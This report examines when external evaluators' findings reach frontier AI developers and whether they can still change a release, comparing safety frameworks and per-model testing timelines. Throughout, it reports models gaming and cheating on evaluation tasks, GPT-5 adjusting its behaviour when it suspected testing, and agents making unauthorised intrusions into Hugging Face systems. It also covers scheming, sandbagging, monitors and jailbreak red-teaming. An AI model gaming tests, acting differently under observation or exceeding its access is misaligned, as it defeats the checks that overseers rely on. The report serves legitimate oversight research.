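# When outside evaluators' findings reach AI companies, and whether they can still affect a release

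## External evaluators and the steps leading to a model release

External evaluators are private or government organisations that test AI models they did not build, or examine the safety practices of the companies that did. A few companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, and also test them before offering them to customers. Evaluators give a model questions and tasks and study what it does. Some test its capabilities, in hacking or biology for instance, while others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for. If a company learns that its model is good at hacking, it can postpone the release or add safeguards, which are measures to limit harm such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering, monitoring and restricting access. In NPR's *This is how evaluators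 test if an AI model is safe*, Patricia Paskov, director of standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, describes a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing that ends with the release decision. A finding can enter that cycle only if it reaches the company early enough to make a fix before the decision.

### Who the evaluators are

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures how much a model can do without human help, such as how long a software task it can finish. Its website lists fifteen model evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026, and METR marks twelve of them as partnerships with the developer. The other three, all on Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, had no company involvement. Without a partnership, METR has to wait until the public can use a model, so those three reports could not have influenced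 the launches.

Apollo Research, a London group, looks for scheming, in which a model hides its aims from the people who oversee it. SecureBio, a nonprofit, measures what models know about biology. Its Virology Capabilities Test consists of practical questions about laboratory work with viruses. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models' hacking, chemical and biological capabilities and tries to break their safeguards. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, focuses on national-security risks in much the same areas.

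Companies often engage several evaluators for one model. OpenAI arranged outside tests of GPT-5 for autonomy, scheming, laboratory planning and offensive hacking, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Google DeepMind (2025) listed Apollo Research among the outside experts that tested Gemini 3. In September 2026 Anthropic announced embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with employee-like access. The field remains small. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that it consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

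No law gives these organisations a right to test a model before release. The European Union's AI Act recommends, but does not require, that large developers engage third-party evaluators, so access depends on the company's consent and a contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes custom agreements whose terms the public rarely sees, and concludes that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

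OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. Evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. It offers all of them payment that doesn't depend on the result, though some decline. METR takes no compensation from the companies, but it accepts model access and free usage, and it has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them. In return for signing, an evaluator may see more than a customer would. OpenAI has supplied early checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), versions with fewer safeguards, and the written reasoning a model produces before it answers, where an evaluator can sometimes see that the model is underperforming on purpose.

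### The steps of a release, and who decides at each

Each of the three companies has published a safety framework, a voluntary policy that links levels of dangerous capability to the safeguards the company promises before going further. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that such policies share, including conditions for halting a deployment and timelines for evaluations. OpenAI published version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April 2025 and still called it the foundation of its approach in May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). By August, the company was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April.

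A release begins with training, during which the developer saves a series of checkpoints. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies during development only in some cases. If the company's forecasts suggest a severe risk before external deployment, it selects a checkpoint to assess. Models at the level OpenAI calls Critical, meaning that they open a new route to severe harm, need safeguards while still in development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, announced the first model to reach that level, because of its cybersecurity skills. Google DeepMind checks various checkpoints at the end of a round of post-training, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour. At Anthropic,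 a designated staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer approves the relevant development and deployment decisions.

The next step is internal deployment, when the company's own staff and systems start to use the model, often before any customer can. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks exposed kinds of failure that pre-deployment evaluations had missed, and that the company paused access. Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated High in cybersecurity, one level below Critical, needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. Google DeepMind requires an internal governance body to accept the remaining risk before "high-risk" internal deployments of models that have reached its thresholds for automating AI research or for misalignment. It doesn't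 require this for misuse, reasoning that background checks and access restrictions already deal with insiders. Anthropic has promised an analysis only after the fact, to be published within 30 days of determining that an internally deployed model poses significantly greater risks, of misalignment or automated research, than any it has publicly analysed.

Then the developer picks the checkpoint it intends to release. None of the frameworks assigns this choice to a named body, but they do cover how to test the candidate and whether older results still apply. OpenAI tests its "deployment candidate" at the highest settings, in a variant that almost never refuses, to approximate what a determined misuser could get out of it. Evaluators call this elicitation. Google DeepMind compares the size, provenance and general benchmark scores of a new version with those of the last one it fully assessed,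 and repeats the full assessment only where a gain in capability could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. An external evaluator who tested an earlier checkpoint must also judge whether those results still apply, and depends on the company to learn what has changed.

The frameworks differ most in their internal review and sign-off. At OpenAI, the results of automated tests go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which may include third-party evaluations. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also reads a Safeguards Report and then recommends deployment, further testing or stronger protection. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation. The board's Safety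 and Security Committee can review decisions and, according to OpenAI (2025), delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, but the power to reverse a decision belongs to the board itself.

Anthropic's CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer judge the risk and decide on any deployment plans that follow. After approving a Risk Report, the company's periodic account of the dangers of its models, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. They need prior approval from the board and Trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rival models impose the same risks anyway. Google DeepMind's framework requires an "appropriate governance function" to find the remaining risk acceptable, but does not say who that is. Elsewhere the company has described a Responsibility and Safety Council that reviews safety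 assessments, but has not identified it as that function. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* fairly calls the governance section thin, since it is only one paragraph long.

Many models reach a few outsiders first, in a limited preview. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* describes a case from November 2026 in which a small group of vetted customers received the model on the first day, and all approved customers of the same programme were to follow over the coming weeks. A preview is already a launch in the sense that people outside the company can use the model. Under Google DeepMind's rules, the company may skip its critical capability assessment for low-risk deployments "to a small number of trusted testers" if the governance function agrees, so outsiders may have a model before the company has completed its main test of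 it.

Developers usually publish a system card at general launch, reporting the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Later updates to the model may restart the review. OpenAI's framework covers updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability, and changes that make an existing report inapplicable, such as opening a model to outside fine-tuning. Google DeepMind may revise its risk assessment in response to incidents after release. Anthropic issues a new Risk Report every three to six months, regardless of when it releases models.

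### Whether a company must wait for an outside result

None of the three frameworks requires the company to delay a launch until an external evaluator has reported. OpenAI promises to work with third parties on a dangerous capability if it decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing, but only "when available and feasible". Outside tests of safeguards are subject to a similar condition. The Safety Advisory Group may also seek an independent expert opinion and consider it as part of the evidence. OpenAI judges whether these conditions are met, and it does not commit to a minimum test length or a deadline for results.

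Anthropic sets deadlines for external review of its Risk Reports, which cover models it has already deployed. An external reviewer receives the report within a week of its submission to the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days of that. The review can thus end 37 days after the board receives the report, and later still after the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. Anthropic must commission a review only if the report covers a model over its threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would consider important, or if the Trust requests one, a power Anthropic added in April 2026. The company intends to work toward finishing the external review before the board's own and says it may require this later. Anthropic also usually seeks informal comments on the draft from trusted outsiders,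 which are more useful for a launch because any received in time go to the two officers before they decide.

At Google DeepMind the wording is looser. The company involves external parties "where required or appropriate" and may consult external evaluations "as appropriate".

There is a practical case for such wording. With only a few dozen evaluators in the world, a company required to wait might find nobody suitable available, and its release dates would then depend on another organisation's schedule. But companies already delay models on their own judgement, which weakens this argument. OpenAI, for example, held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Companies currently decide for themselves whether to wait for an outside result, but the frameworks could treat an outstanding one as another reason to delay.

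### Access, delivery and publication

Accounts of outside testing often fail to distinguish three dates. The access date, when an evaluator can first run tests, opens the testing window. The delivery date is the day the developer receives the findings. The publication date is the day the public can read them, in the system card or in the evaluator's own report.

Suppose an evaluator gets access on 1 May, runs its last test on 10 May and sends its findings on 13 May, and the company launches on 15 May with a summary in the system card. A journalist could truthfully write that outsiders had the model for two weeks before launch, but the people deciding on the release had the findings for only two days. The time left between delivery and the planned launch limits what anyone can still change. The access date affects the decision only indirectly, by setting the earliest day a finding could exist.

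The publication date is even less informative about when a company received the findings. METR dates its GPT-5 report 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI launched the model. OpenAI reviewed the report before publication, so it must have had the results by then, but the date does not show whether it had them for a day or for weeks. An evaluator may also send a warning before writing anything formal, so a single evaluation can have several delivery dates.

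The date evaluators deliver their results to the company is harder to find in print than the publication date or the testing window. Reports carry their publication dates, and evaluators have begun to disclose their testing windows, as SecureBio did for OpenAI's Astra. This is partly because several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluation conditions, under which at least 20 business days are often necessary. There is no similar practice for delivery dates. In its framework, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, the results and the reasoning behind a deployment, but does not mention when outside findings arrived.

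Confidentiality makes it harder for evaluators to fill this gap. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published, confidential information includes what the evaluator learns about the company's business and products, the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the agreement. Read literally, these terms would require an evaluator to get OpenAI's written approval, for both the finding and the launch plan, before writing that it had reported a problem three days before the planned launch. One excerpt exempts results obtained from the public version, but an evaluator can get those only after launch. The company knows the dates of the report and the launch and could publish both in the system card, which would also show readers how long it had spent considering the findings.

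## Why the date of a finding limits what it can change

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) includes timing in its definition of control over AI, which requires that identifiable people be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop or limit the action "while intervention can still alter the outcome". Before a launch, they have only the days between the finding and the release.

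### Testing, reporting and time left

The period between an evaluator's first access and the launch has three parts:

days from access to launch = testing + reporting + time left

If the company has already set the dates for access and launch, each extra day of testing leaves it one less day to respond. Suppose it gives an evaluator access 28 days before launch, and the evaluator needs three days to write up the results. The company then has 15 days to act if testing takes 10 days, but only five if testing takes 20. The evaluator is more likely to find something serious in the longer test, but the company has a third as much time to deal with it.

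The calculation applies to each finding separately. An evaluator who notices a problem on the fifth day and tells the company at once leaves it 23 days, even if other tests run for weeks. Early warnings are therefore valuable, but early signs can be hard to interpret. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to the OpenAI agents that compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Engineers had seen some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit about two months later, in July, even though the company had full access to its own systems. This is one incident, and the paper draws no general ratio from it, but an outside evaluator with less access would probably not have been quicker.

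The company also needs time to consider the findings. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to state how long their safety teams had to interpret the results before deployment. It says that a period of only a few hours or days "signals a hurried approach to risk management". Its sample answer describes a company that finishes testing on 23 December, discusses the results from 1 to 15 January and launches on 25 January, 33 days after the last test.

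### Responses and how long they take

A company can respond to a bad result in several ways. The durations below are illustrative guesses, and a company that had prepared in advance could move faster.

| Response | What the company has to do | Illustrative duration |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the system card | Describe the finding and agree the text with the evaluator | Up to 2 days |
| Change a filter | Adjust it, then check what it misses and what harmless requests it blocks | 2 to 7 days |
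| Limit access | Switch off a feature, or restrict the model to vetted customers | 1 to 5 days, longer if no vetting exists |
| Train further | Prepare data, train, and test the new version | 2 to 6 weeks |
| Delay the launch | Decide, and tell customers and partners | Hours to decide |
| Cancel the launch | Decide, and write off or rework the model | Hours to decide |

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes giving regulators similar options. If tests did not show that a model was acceptably safe, regulators could require more tests, more safeguards or more post-training on different data.

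If responding to a finding takes longer than the time left before launch, the company must either postpone the launch or go without the response. For example, if a problem calls for three weeks of further training, a company that hears of it 22 days before launch can do the training on schedule, but one that hears six days before would have to postpone the launch by 15 days to do it. If the company judges the harm that the training would prevent to be as bad as losing ten days of sales, it will train the model further after the early warning but launch as planned after the late one, although the finding is the same. A late finding therefore has to be more serious than an early one to get the same response.

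Unlike other responses, delaying or cancelling a release remains possible even the evening before launch. But a late finding can leave the company with little between adding a sentence to the system card and postponing the release, and many findings will seem to call for something in between. The company also weighs these options itself, although much of the harm might fall on other people.

Missing the launch date matters less if the company can undo the launch. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) notes in a footnote that a developer can take a model off its public interface to end misuse by customers. The developer can't undo training in the same way, because someone could still steal the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

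### METR and GPT-5

According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before OpenAI launched the model on 7 August. The compilation rests on AI-assisted research with spot checks, so the first two dates are less certain than the launch date. They are consistent with OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card, which gives the length of METR's work as three weeks. Three weeks from 10 July is 31 July.

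The preliminary results came on Friday 1 August, 22 days after access began and six days before the launch on Thursday 7 August. Only three full working days fell in between. On the illustrative durations above, that was enough time for OpenAI to reword the system card and perhaps to tighten a filter or withhold a feature. Three weeks of further training, starting on 1 August, would have delayed the launch to 22 August.

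OpenAI did not have to choose, because METR found no reason for alarm. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to mislead them strategically or sabotage their work, or to be capable of "rogue replication", which means copying itself and continuing to run outside human control.

This was a favourable case. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that greater access and better evaluation methods had allowed "a more meaningful evaluation than with past models". Even so, the window was too short to fit both a full test and a considered response from OpenAI. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which helps companies comply with the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Counted from 10 July, that period would have ended on 6 August, the day before the launch. METR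 would have needed the model about a week earlier to finish a test of that length and still leave OpenAI six days to respond.

For some risks, 10 July was already too late. METR noted in the system card that if it had found significant risks, the best time to mitigate them would have passed before it received access. The risks it was studying also arise from internal use and theft of the model's weights, both of which can happen before launch. Findings about these risks are therefore needed before internal deployment starts, or even earlier, during training. METR accepts that testing before launch can prevent many other harms, such as cybercrime by customers, and wants developers to keep doing it.

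METR partly addressed this by building a margin into its conclusions. It judged that they would probably still hold after further development, as long as the improvement was no larger than the one from o3, an earlier OpenAI model, to GPT-5. Conclusions with such a margin also cover somewhat stronger models that the company has yet to finish, so they arrive early for those models.

### Early checkpoints and final ones

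A company could leave itself more time by handing over the model sooner, but the evaluator would then test a less finished version. Earlier snapshots are often less capable, as *STREAM* notes, so a reassuring result on one may not hold for the released model. The final checkpoint is the right one to test, but it may exist only briefly before launch. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, favour giving evaluators more time but warn that a model may change so much over 20 business days that the evaluator's version no longer resembles the released one closely enough.

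SecureBio's results on GPT-5 show how hard it can be to compare versions. The system card labels one version 13 July and another 26 July. If those are the dates OpenAI saved them, the second was only 12 days old at launch. On a test of knowledge about human pathogens, the 13 July version scored 53.7% and the 26 July version 42.9%. The later version was a "helpful-only" variant, one without the usual training to refuse, so its lower score doesn't show that GPT-5 lost knowledge in those two weeks. OpenAI's o3 showed a similar gap, with 58.3% for its ordinary variant and 46.0% for its helpful-only variant. An evaluator who sees a difference between two checkpoints has to work out whether further training or a change in safeguards caused it, which also takes testing time.

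The usual compromise is a long test of an early checkpoint and a short repeat on the final one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer as saying "we typically repeat evaluations as a frontier AI nears or completes training." *STREAM* asks a developer that tested only earlier versions to estimate how far their capabilities differ from the released model's. The developer could run both on a benchmark where neither scores near the maximum, or describe the training that came in between.

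Suppose an evaluator receives an early checkpoint 60 days before launch, tests it for 30 days and takes three more to report. The company then has 27 days to address the findings. The final checkpoint arrives ten days before launch, and after four days of repeat tests and one day of reporting, the company has five days to address anything new. Early testing gives more time to fix problems already visible in the early checkpoint, but the company still has little time to fix those that appear only late in training. If it trains the model further to fix a problem, someone has to test the new version before relying on the fix.

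### The case for short testing windows

According to Charnock and colleagues, an evaluator with one to three weeks can use existing tools and basic prompting to find obvious vulnerabilities and get a rough idea of capabilities, but usually has no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. An evaluator with twenty business days or more can do both, so the results are more reliable. A short window is easier for the developer, which can keep to its release schedule and needs fewer staff to support the evaluator.

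Many releases are modest updates, and repeating a full evaluation for each would be wasteful. If an earlier conclusion had enough margin, the evaluator only has to confirm that the new model stays within it, which could take days. But someone must first measure how large the update is, and the margin shrinks as models approach dangerous levels. Charnock and colleagues would allow lighter access for minor updates, with fewer tools and less information, but even their lightest level of access includes at least 20 business days.

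Companies can also shorten their response to a finding by preparing safeguards in advance. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology without definitive evidence that it had reached that level, describing it as "on the cusp". It activated the corresponding safeguards, mainly to be ready for later updates, so a late and alarming result on High-level biological risk would have required much less work. Such preparation is a better argument for a short window than the small size of an update, though it helps only with dangers the company has foreseen.

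Automation might shorten the testing itself. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a new model's benchmark scores from a few known ones, using the results of older models. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, the median error was 12 points with one known score and 3.7 points with ten. An evaluator could run ten benchmarks, estimate the rest and use the days saved for something else. But the predictions are likely to be wrong for a model that departs from the pattern of its predecessors, which is when evaluators' help matters most for a release decision. People also notice things that automated checks are not designed to detect. In the GPT-5 evaluation, an AI monitor reviewed 789 runs and found no clear evidence that the model was underperforming on purpose. METR's staff, reading by hand, saw that the model sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach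 accordingly.

More computing capacity would help too. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that researchers often share a single, rate-limited connection to the model and quickly reach their usage caps. An evaluator who needs 10,000 runs will take ten days at a limit of 1,000 a day, and raising the limit to 5,000 would cut this to two. Charnock and colleagues add that deeper access, such as to the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word, can give statistically reliable results from fewer samples. They don't consider it a substitute for time, since evaluators usually need longer to use additional access.

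Testing across checkpoints also makes a short final testing window reasonable, if evaluators have already had months of access. For GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, outside testers had snapshots from early March, as miclchen notes. The value of that earlier access is a reason to start outside testing early, and a short window isn't justified when evaluators first see the model a week before launch.

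Staged access adds a second launch date, which changes what a finding can still affect. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) cites the gradual release of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, as the classic example of using time as a policy tool. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) makes a formal argument for staged access in the case of hacking. A defender has to build and test a patch, whereas an attacker only has to weaponise the flaw, so equal access speeds up the attacker more. Giving defenders the model first compensates for this, and it was the developer's best choice in 80 to 95% of the paper's simulations. The simulations used language models' estimates as inputs, so the percentages are less persuasive than the reasoning.

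If general release follows a preview by four weeks, a developer that receives a finding on the day of the preview has those four weeks to act on it. This helps with harms that grow with the number of users. It does little about a model that misbehaves while working for its first customers, and if the developer publishes the weights, there is no later release stage to delay.

The last argument is that delay makes customers wait longer for a better model, loses the company revenue, and may let a rival launch first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models that rivalry. In its illustrative calculation, three competing companies pass through a period of rapid AI progress in 18 months, or in 69 months under a common limit on the share of resources each devotes to research. The White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety audits, doesn't slow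 the race in this model, because each company still gains as much from speed. The calculation is about research rather than launch dates, but it helps explain why a company might see a two-week delay as expensive even when the public would benefit. *The Oracle's Gambit* leaves open how to align a developer's private cost of delay with the interests of society.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each company publish how long it took to build a model, how long an independent team took to check it, and a rule, set in advance, on what the team must complete before the next step. If testing ran over, the launch would be delayed, and the company could not make up the lost days by spending less time responding to the findings. The researchers concede that companies will try to game the criteria and that a long check can still be a poor one. They would make the rule binding only later, through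 a contract with an outside supervisor, because a rule that bound only the first company to adopt it would put that company at a disadvantage.

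## How much testing time evaluators had, model by model

Rosenbacke and colleagues want each company to publish how long an outside team took to check a model. Companies don't do this consistently, but some system cards and evaluators' reports mention a date or a number of days. miclchen used AI assistance to collect such mentions for models released between March 2023 and April 2026. The table combines that collection with METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, and with METR's and OpenAI's documents on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model of summer 2026. Rows that depend on miclchen's collection are less certain. A dash means the row's source gives no date or detail.

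| Model | Evaluator | Version tested | Access began | Length of testing | First results delivered | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Outside experts | – | Recruiting from August 2022 | – | – | March 2023 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Outside testing groups | February 2024 checkpoint | – | "A number of weeks" | – | February 2024 |
| GPT-4o | Outside red-teamers | Several snapshots | Early March 2024 | About 2.5 months before launch | – | 13 May 2024 |
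| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | – | – | Mostly one week | – | February 2025 |
| GPT-4.5 | METR | Earlier checkpoint | – | 7 days | – | February 2025 |
| o3 and o4-mini | METR | – | – | 15 days, or three weeks | – | April 2025 |
| GPT-5 | METR | More than one checkpoint | 10 July 2025 | Three weeks | 1 August | 7 August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute | Early snapshot | 22 September 2025 | Under a week | – | 29 September 2025 |
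| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo Research | – | – | Under a week | – | 29 September 2025 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | Early and final checkpoints | 4 November 2025 | Two weeks | 14 November | November 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute | – | 13 November 2025 | 8 days | – | 24 November 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | – | – | One week | – | 24 November 2025 |
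| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AI Security Institute | – | – | 3 working days | – | 5 February 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | – | – | One week | – | 5 February 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | Two checkpoints | 24 January 2026 | Less than the 12 days to launch | – | 5 February 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | Two pre-release checkpoints | 2 April 2026 | 8 days | – | April 2026 |
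| GPT-5.6 Sol | Four private red-teaming organisations | Model with its safeguards | 3 June 2026 | Over a month | During testing | Preview in June, general release 9 July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | Final checkpoint and a "railfree" version | – | – | By 26 June | Preview in June, general release 9 July 2026 |

Nearly all the delivery dates for findings come from METR's work on OpenAI models. For most other rows, the dates give at best an upper limit on the time the company had to respond. The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Opus 4.5 for eight days starting on Thursday 13 November 2025, so it finished around 20 November. If it had reported that evening, Anthropic would have had four days, including a weekend, before the launch on Monday 24 November. SecureBio finished testing GPT-5.5 on 9 April 2026 and the model launched before the end of the month, so OpenAI had at most three weeks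 to respond.

METR mostly runs a fixed set of tasks and measures how many the model completes. The long periods near the top of the table came from a different kind of work. In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting experts to probe GPT-4, attack it and give general feedback. GPT-4 launched seven months later, but nobody has said how much of that time any one expert had the model. The GPT-4o testers were red-teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, and they tested versions from several stages of training and safety work. They continued until late June 2024, about six weeks after the launch. The drop from seven months for GPT-4 to seven days for GPT-4.5 therefore doesn't show that evaluators had a thirtieth of the time to do a similar job.

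Testers worked on a February 2024 checkpoint of Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks". The model launched the same month, so at most four weeks can have passed between the checkpoint and the launch, and some of the testing may have happened after the launch.

### Days of access and days of work

The testing times in the table are not all measured the same way. The seven days for GPT-4.5 are days of access. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR said only that it did most of the work in a single week. The three days for Claude Opus 4.6 are working days, and the eight for GPT-5.5 are calendar days.

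This may explain the conflict over o3. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini puts METR's work at 15 days, while METR's own report gives "only three weeks". The figures agree if OpenAI counted only working days. Or OpenAI may have counted from the first test to the last, and METR may have included the time it took to analyse the results and write them up. The second explanation seems likelier because OpenAI wrote that the work "spanned" 15 days, which fits calendar days better, but this is a guess. METR had 10 or 11 working days for testing if OpenAI meant calendar days, and 15 if it meant working days.

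Giving the first and last dates of testing would remove the ambiguity. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI's card lists SecureBio's testing dates as 2 to 9 April, so readers can work out that the eight days included six weekdays and the Easter weekend.

Evaluators can also receive access well before they can use it fully. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. The model launched on 5 February, 12 days after the first checkpoint arrived. Apollo has indicated that it had less than those 12 days for testing, and it declined to give a formal assessment of the model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the UK AI Security Institute had an early snapshot seven days before launch, and Charnock and colleagues say that it and Apollo had less than a week for their evaluations. Anthropic called this "fairly short notice".

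### METR's two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR published the most detailed public timeline of an outside test, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It received an early checkpoint on Tuesday 4 November 2025. The next day it got a second connection that also showed the model's written reasoning, and it sent OpenAI questions about how the company had trained the model and was using it. Another checkpoint arrived on Friday the 7th. OpenAI answered the most critical questions on Monday the 10th, and on the 11th it told METR that the checkpoint from the 7th was the final one.

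On the 12th, OpenAI warned METR that a bug might have affected this checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on Friday the 14th. METR collected all the results in its published report after the warning, except those it attributes to the early checkpoint. It therefore began collecting its main results on the ninth day of a two-week evaluation.

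METR could still produce a lot in that time because it had automated most of the testing. Its main measurement rests on hundreds of attempts at software and research tasks. An AI monitor searched 385 of these for cheating and flagged 27. METR's staff read those 27 and confirmed cheating in 14. METR published the report on 19 November, so it must have done all this within a week of the warning. An evaluator that had to write new tests, or had people working alongside the model in a laboratory, could not have started again so quickly.

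The days before the warning were still useful. METR read failed attempts by the early checkpoint to see whether some of METR's tasks were broken. It also gave the models two projects that would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. The early checkpoint tried each project three times and the final one tried each twice, and all ten attempts failed. Early access worked well here because the versions were only days apart and performed alike.

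If METR published on launch day, as it did with GPT-5, OpenAI had the preliminary findings for five days before the launch, including only two full working days. OpenAI had roughly as long with GPT-5, although METR's testing was a week shorter this time. METR again found little risk of the kinds it studied, so OpenAI didn't need the time to fix anything.

Part of METR's conclusion applied to models it had not tested. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of about two hours and 40 minutes, meaning that it could complete tasks that take skilled people that long about half the time. METR then extended the recent trend and estimated that OpenAI's models would reach 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026 in the worst case, which it considered too short to pose the dangers it was studying. GPT-5.5 launched that April, and METR lists no report of its own on it. The forecast therefore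 covered GPT-5.5 months before any evaluator could have tested it. But METR warned that an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power could break the trend, so someone still had to check whether GPT-5.5 had stayed on it.

### GPT-5.6 and later models

At the US government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview to a small group of trusted partners, and it continued testing during the preview. The preview apparently started on 26 June 2026, the day METR (2026) published its evaluation. General release followed on 9 July, when OpenAI published the full *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

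Four private red-teaming organisations, which the card doesn't name, had access from 3 June. They looked for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get past a model's safeguards on many different requests. They had 23 days before the preview and 36 before the general release, when most customers could first use the model. OpenAI reported that it used the 13 days in between to test and strengthen its safeguards with expert organisations. The 36-day figure is relevant to misuse by the general public, and the 23-day figure to harm among the first customers.

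The staged release also gives a minimum for how long OpenAI had the findings before the general release, which can rarely be worked out from the record. OpenAI approved the evaluation before METR published it, so it must have had the findings by 26 June, at least 13 days before the general release. They included METR's statement that it could not measure the model's time horizon robustly because the model cheated so often. OpenAI could have considered this before the general release, though not necessarily before the preview.

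The card gives no start date or duration for the other outside evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol, by SecureBio, Apollo Research, the UK AI Security Institute and Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities. It does describe what they tested, including the two pre-release checkpoints and the "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual guardrails, that SecureBio received. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, published about three months earlier, included SecureBio's dates, so disclosure has not improved steadily from one launch to the next.

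GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity, began to reach customers on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation, a check for unwanted behaviour, that the model had to pass before internal use. A period of restricted deployment followed before more staff could use the model as a coding agent. OpenAI also paused internal work that didn't comply with its new safeguards. OpenAI's account of its own controls does not mention external evaluators. An outside finding could have informed the decision on internal use only if it had reached OpenAI before the internal rollout. METR's list of evaluations contains no report on Astra.

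The same list dates a report on Claude Opus 5.5 to 22 September 2026, the day the model launched, and marks it as a partnership with the developer. METR could hardly have finished the report by then without earlier access, but the list does not show when access began.

### What the dates leave out

The table includes only tests whose length someone disclosed, and they may not be representative. An evaluator with little time has a reason to say so, because it explains gaps in the results. A company has a reason to mention a long test, because it makes the launch look careful. OpenAI gave the start date of the month-long red-teaming of GPT-5.6 in a card that also called its safeguard testing more intensive than for any earlier release. Because these incentives favor disclosing both short and long tests, the typical undisclosed test could be longer or shorter than those in the table.

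A testing window also includes days when evaluators can't do useful work. METR waited five days for OpenAI's answers about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and a bug made part of its earlier testing obsolete. Equipment can also limit how much testing evaluators do in the time they have. Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 197 challenges that involved breaking into current software and hardware, and the number it could run on each model depended on which devices were available.

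The number of testers matters as much as the number of days. Two people working for 20 days and eight people working for five both do 40 days of work, but the smaller team has time to look at a strange result and design a new test for it. The UK AI Security Institute examined four aspects of GPT-5.6 Sol: its hacking ability, whether it would sabotage safety research, how easily others could monitor it, and how well its safeguards held. If one group had split a four-week window equally among the four, each would have had a week. The card doesn't say how the institute divided the work.

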